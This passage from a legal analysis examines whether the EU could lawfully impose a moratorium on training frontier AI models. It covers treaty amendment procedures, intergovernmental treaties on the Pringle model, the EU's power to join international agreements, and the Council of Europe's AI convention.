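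Whether Article 352 can supply a missing power depends largely on why the power is missing. Crypto-assets are not mentioned because they did not exist when the treaties were drafted. Age does not explain the lack of a general safety power, because governments knew in 2007 that technologies could be dangerous. They gave the EU specific powers over some dangers and excluded harmonisation for others. Reading Article 352 as a general safety power would undo that choice, and Opinion 2/94 is an obstacle to that reading even if every government agrees.

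Unanimity would therefore make a lawsuit less likely, but it would not cure a legal defect. A government that took office within the two-month limit for suing could challenge a law its predecessor had supported, and developers could still raise the defect in national courts years later. Governments sure of unanimity would have to choose between taking that risk and changing the treaties to settle the matter.

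## Treaty amendment and agreements between states

A treaty amendment could give the EU a clear power to stop the training of models that nobody intends to sell, but every member state would have to ratify it. Governments could act sooner through an agreement among themselves or with countries outside the EU. Such an agreement would bind the states that joined it but would not expand the EU's power to legislate.

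### The ordinary revision procedure

Article 48 of the European Union's founding treaty, the Treaty on European Union, provides an ordinary procedure for amendments and some simplified ones. The ordinary procedure has five steps:

1. A national government, the Parliament or the Commission submits a proposal to the Council, which forwards it to the European Council. National parliaments receive notice.
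2. The European Council consults the Parliament and the Commission, then decides by simple majority (14 of 27) whether to examine the proposal.
3. If it agrees, its president calls a Convention, an assembly of members of national parliaments and the European Parliament, heads of state or government, and the Commission. The Convention adopts recommendations by consensus. For a limited amendment, the European Council may skip this step if the Parliament consents.
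4. A conference of national governments settles the text "by common accord", so each government has a veto.
5. Every member state ratifies the amendment under its own constitution, which in some countries can mean a referendum.

If four fifths of the member states have ratified an amendment two years after its signature and others are having difficulty ratifying it, the matter returns to the European Council. The leaders can discuss it but cannot bring the amendment into force without the missing ratifications.

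The last major amendment, the Lisbon Treaty, shows how long treaty amendment can take. Governments signed it on 13 December 2007 and it entered into force on 1 December 2009, according to the European Union's consolidated treaties (2012). Irish voters had rejected it in June 2008 and approved it in a second referendum in October 2009. Much of the text came from an earlier constitutional treaty, which a Convention began drafting in February 2002 and which French and Dutch voters rejected in 2005. The reform took nearly eight years from the Convention's first meeting to the Lisbon Treaty's entry into force.

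An amendment of one article should be quicker to negotiate than a treaty like Lisbon, but not necessarily quicker to ratify. If governments signed it in June 2027 and ratification took as long as Lisbon's, it would enter into force around May 2029. The EU would then still have to pass the moratorium itself, whereas in September 2026 Amodei was warning of dangers six to twelve months away.

### Why simplified revision cannot add the power

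The shorter amendment procedure in Article 48(6) TEU could not be used to extend Article 114 to AI training with no link to the market. The procedure applies to Part Three of the TFEU, which covers the EU's internal policies and includes Article 114. The European Council decides unanimously, without a Convention or a conference of governments, and every member state must then approve the decision. But the decision "shall not increase the competences conferred on the Union", and this amendment would increase them.

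The Court of Justice reviews such decisions, so governments could not avoid the limit by calling the change a clarification. In March 2011 the European Council used Article 48(6) to add a paragraph to Article 136 TFEU stating that the euro countries may set up a fund to support one another in a crisis. In November 2012 the Court upheld the decision in *Pringle* (C-370/12) because the new paragraph gave the EU no power and only confirmed one the states already had. By the same reasoning, a simplified revision could confirm that member states may agree on a training moratorium among themselves, but it could not let the EU impose one. Even the 2011 amendment did not enter into force until May 2013.

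Under a further shortcut in Article 48(7) TEU, the European Council can replace unanimity with qualified majority voting in a given field, unless a national parliament objects within six months. Article 353 TFEU excludes the flexibility clause, Article 352, from this procedure, so member states would keep their vetoes under it.

### What an amendment would have to say

The central provision could be short:

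"The European Parliament and the Council, acting in accordance with the ordinary legislative procedure, may prohibit, suspend or require authorisation for the development, possession or use of technologies that pose a serious risk of mass loss of life or of irreversible loss of human control, whether or not any resulting product is intended for the market."

The final clause would matter most, because it removes the need for a link with trade, which a ban on purely internal training lacks. Governments should also add the field to the list of shared competences in Article 4 TFEU. A matching objective in Article 3 of the Treaty on European Union would also help.

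Article 114 applies only where no more specific article does, so a law mainly about dangerous technology might have to be based on the new article instead, and companies could dispute which parts of the AI Act belonged there. Using the same legislative procedure for both articles would limit this disruption, since *British American Tobacco* suggests that citing the wrong article matters less when the procedure is unaffected. Supporters of a moratorium would also want a clause like Article 193, so that a weak EU law could not block stronger national ones.

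Deciding how broadly to define the technologies is harder. An article limited to AI would be easier to explain to voters, but the next dangerous technology would need another amendment. The draft's wider wording might cover some genetic engineering, and governments would worry about what else the EU could use it to ban. Governments have accepted a narrow version before, in the Euratom Treaty of 1957, which gave a separate European community powers over radiation protection and the inspection of nuclear material. That treaty was meant mainly to promote nuclear power. After the Dublin meeting, a similar bargain that combines money for AI development with powers to restrain it may be the most realistic model.

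### The Parliament's proposals of November 2023

The European Parliament has already proposed a general revision of the Treaties, adopting its proposals on 22 November 2023 by 291 votes to 274, with 44 abstentions (European Parliament (2023)). The proposals, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *European Parliament proposals for the amendment of the Treaties* (2023), would extend majority voting and give the Parliament the right to initiate laws. The new competences they list include exclusive EU competence over the environment and shared competence over public health, civil protection, industry and education, but none over AI.

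The civil protection proposal could matter most for a moratorium. If governments made civil protection a shared competence and dropped the exclusion of harmonisation from Article 196 TFEU, the EU could plausibly base a training ban on that article without showing an effect on trade. Shared competence over cross-border health threats might also support limits on models that help design pathogens. However, the Parliament wants to replace Article 122, the basis for fast Council measures in an economic emergency, with an emergency clause under full parliamentary scrutiny. That might make it harder to adopt a pause within days of an accident.

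The proposals have stalled at the second step. The Council of the European Union notified national parliaments of them on 18 December 2023. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, said the European Council now had to decide whether to call a Convention. Daniel Freund (2023), a German Green who helped draft the proposals, hoped for that decision in the first half of 2024 and a Convention after that year's European elections. No Convention had met by early December 2026, and the European Council had announced no vote on calling one. In May 2022, 13 governments had signed a paper opposing hasty moves towards treaty change, which left exactly the 14 needed for a simple majority to call a Convention.

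### A treaty among willing member states

Governments that want a moratorium could sign their own treaty outside EU law. The 17 countries then using the euro did this in February 2012 to create the European Stability Mechanism, the crisis fund at issue in *Pringle*. The treaty took effect less than eight months later, partly because it needed ratification only by states holding 90% of the fund's capital, so no small country could delay it.

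Thomas Pringle, an independent member of the Irish parliament, argued that the fund encroached on the EU's powers. The Court of Justice, sitting with all 27 judges, disagreed. It classed the fund as economic policy, where states had kept their powers, and found no specific article that would have let the EU create it. The judges did not decide whether the EU could have used Article 352, because the EU had not done so and had no duty to. Member states may therefore act by agreement among themselves where the EU has no specific power, even if Article 352 might also have allowed the EU to act.

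Agreements between member states must still respect EU law. The Court of Justice has noted that member states may not conclude agreements that could affect common EU rules or alter their scope. This would probably rule out a treaty banning frontier models from the market, since the AI Act already harmonises the sale of AI. It is less clear whether a treaty could ban training models for release, because some of the Act's duties on providers apply during training, and a challenger could argue that the treaty interfered with them. A treaty ban would be legally safest for models that developers never intend to release, since Article 2(8) leaves them outside the Act. Article 114 offers the least support for banning these models, so a treaty could complement an EU market ban.

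The rules on free movement would also apply. If Denmark and Austria closed their data centres to large training runs under a treaty, they would have to justify the restriction on foreign customers as if each had acted alone. *Pringle* would offer them limited protection against claims under the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court held that the Charter did not bind the states when they set up the fund, because they were not implementing EU law. But the Court does apply the Charter when a state relies on an exception to free movement, as Denmark and Austria would.

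The signatories would need somebody to test models and monitor data centres. In *Pringle* the Court let the fund give tasks to the Commission and the European Central Bank because the tasks gave these institutions no power to take decisions of their own and did not change their essential role. By analogy, the AI Office might evaluate models for the signatories, but national authorities or a body the signatories created would have to order a training run suspended. The signatories could send disputes among themselves to the Court under Article 273 TFEU, as the fund's members do.

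EU law allows a group of at least nine member states to act without the others through a procedure called enhanced cooperation. This procedure cannot give the EU a power it lacks, because the participating states can act only within the EU's existing competences.

A treaty among eight or ten states would leave the others free to attract the training that it prohibited. This could eventually strengthen the case for an EU law, because the Commission could then point to conflicting national rules, which it cannot do today. Similarly, five states agreed at Schengen in 1985 to abolish checks at their common borders, and the EU absorbed the resulting rules in 1999. Absorbing them required a treaty amendment, however, and a training ban might need one too if the differences between national rules had little effect on trade.

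### How the EU joins an international agreement

A European treaty would not touch training in America or China, so members of the Parliament have mainly called for a global agreement. The EU can join one in its own name if it has the external power to do so. Article 216 TFEU gives it that power in four situations:

- The treaties provide for the agreement.
- A binding EU act provides for it.
- The agreement is necessary to achieve a treaty objective within the framework of EU policies.
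- The agreement is likely to affect common EU rules or alter their scope.

Article 3(2) makes the power exclusive in some of these cases, including where an agreement may affect common rules. Member states then cannot join in their own right unless the EU authorises them. Where the power is shared, they often sign a "mixed agreement" alongside the EU, and each state ratifies it separately.

Article 218 TFEU sets the procedure for the EU's international agreements. The Council authorises negotiations, usually on the Commission's recommendation, and later adopts one decision to sign the agreement and another to conclude it, which commits the EU. The Parliament must consent if the agreement covers a field where internal EU laws need its approval. The Council normally decides by qualified majority, but it must be unanimous where internal laws would require unanimity, as they do under Article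 352, the flexibility clause. Any member state could therefore veto a pause agreement based on that article, just as it could veto an internal law.

### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The EU has already used Article 114 to sign an AI treaty. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in May 2024. The EU signed it on 5 September 2024.

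The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2024) cites Article 114 as a legal basis for signing the Council of Europe's AI convention, together with Article 218(5), the procedural rule on signature. It does not cite Article 16, on data protection, although the AI Act also rests on that article. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) nevertheless justifies Article 114 on the ground that the convention largely overlaps with the AI Act and has consistent aims, so it should share the Act's main legal basis.

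The same overlap led the Council to claim exclusive competence for the EU. It reasoned in the recitals that the convention might affect the AI Act and related EU laws or alter their scope, so only the EU should become a party. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2024) records 24 votes for signing and three abstentions. In a statement annexed to the record, Portugal insisted that competence was shared, particularly on matters that the AI Act excludes.

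The Parliament consented to concluding the convention on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions (European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) followed on 21 April. It repeated the claim of exclusive competence and again cited Article 114, this time with Article 218(6)(a)(v), the rule on concluding agreements with the Parliament's consent. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May, according to the Council of Europe (2026), about three and a half years after the Council of the EU authorised negotiations.

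The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, before it takes effect. The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists 21 signatories, most recently Albania in June 2026, but only one ratification, by the EU. The signatories include the United States and the United Kingdom but not China.

The convention is a weaker precedent for a training pause than its subject suggests. It requires each party to assess the need for a "moratorium or ban", but only for uses of AI that the party considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). It excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with those values. The European Commission cited the similar exclusion in the AI Act as part of the overlap between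 the two texts. The reasoning behind exclusive competence would not apply to an agreement to stop training, because such an agreement would cover activity that both texts mostly exclude.

The Council of the European Union has stated that the division of powers under any future AI agreement depends on that agreement's features. Under current law, a pause agreement would most likely be mixed, with the EU covering models on the market and the member states covering much of the rest. That could change if the EU adopted even a modest law on training. For example, a duty to report large training runs would create common rules that an international agreement might affect, and national governments could then lose some of their freedom to negotiate a pause themselves.

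### Whether an agreement can supply a missing power

A treaty with the United States and China would not by itself give the EU the power it lacks to impose a moratorium. Article 216(2) makes agreements concluded by the EU binding on its institutions and member states, but the EU must first have the power to conclude them. In Opinion 2/94 the Court held that the principle of conferral applies to both internal and international action. Article 207(6) similarly prevents the EU from using trade agreements to change the division of powers between itself and its member states.

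The best counterargument is that Article 216 lets the EU conclude an agreement "necessary" for a treaty objective even before it has legislated on the matter. The Court confirmed this in 2017, when Germany disputed the EU's power to take positions on changes to an international rail convention (C-600/14). But the EU could have passed internal rules in that case under the treaties' transport article, so the judgment does not show that the EU can conclude an agreement where it could never pass the corresponding law.

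Foreign policy is a partial exception. Under Article 37 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU may conclude agreements within its common foreign and security policy, which covers all questions relating to the Union's security. A pause written as an arms-control treaty, with inspections of the kind Voss proposed, might well fall within that policy. The Council would have to agree unanimously, and the treaties rule out legislative acts in this field. The EU could therefore promise other countries that it would support a pause, but the member states would have to pass the laws binding laboratories, because the EU could not do so under its foreign-policy powers.

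An agreement that let each country choose how to restrict training could still indirectly support a moratorium under Article 114, by giving the Commission evidence that national laws would diverge, as the tobacco guidelines did for the menthol ban. This would work for training with a commercial purpose, but would do less for a private experiment with no effect on the market, which member states would have to restrict under their own laws.

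Governments can check whether the EU has the power to conclude an agreement before they commit to it. Under Article 218(11), a member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission may ask the Court whether a planned agreement is compatible with the treaties. If the Court finds it incompatible, the agreement cannot enter into force unless the parties change it or the member states amend the treaties. The Council used an earlier version of this procedure to obtain Opinion 2/94, in which the Court found that the Community lacked the power to join the European Convention on Human Rights. The Lisbon Treaty supplied that power 13 years later, but in December 2014 the Court rejected the first draft accession agreement on other grounds.
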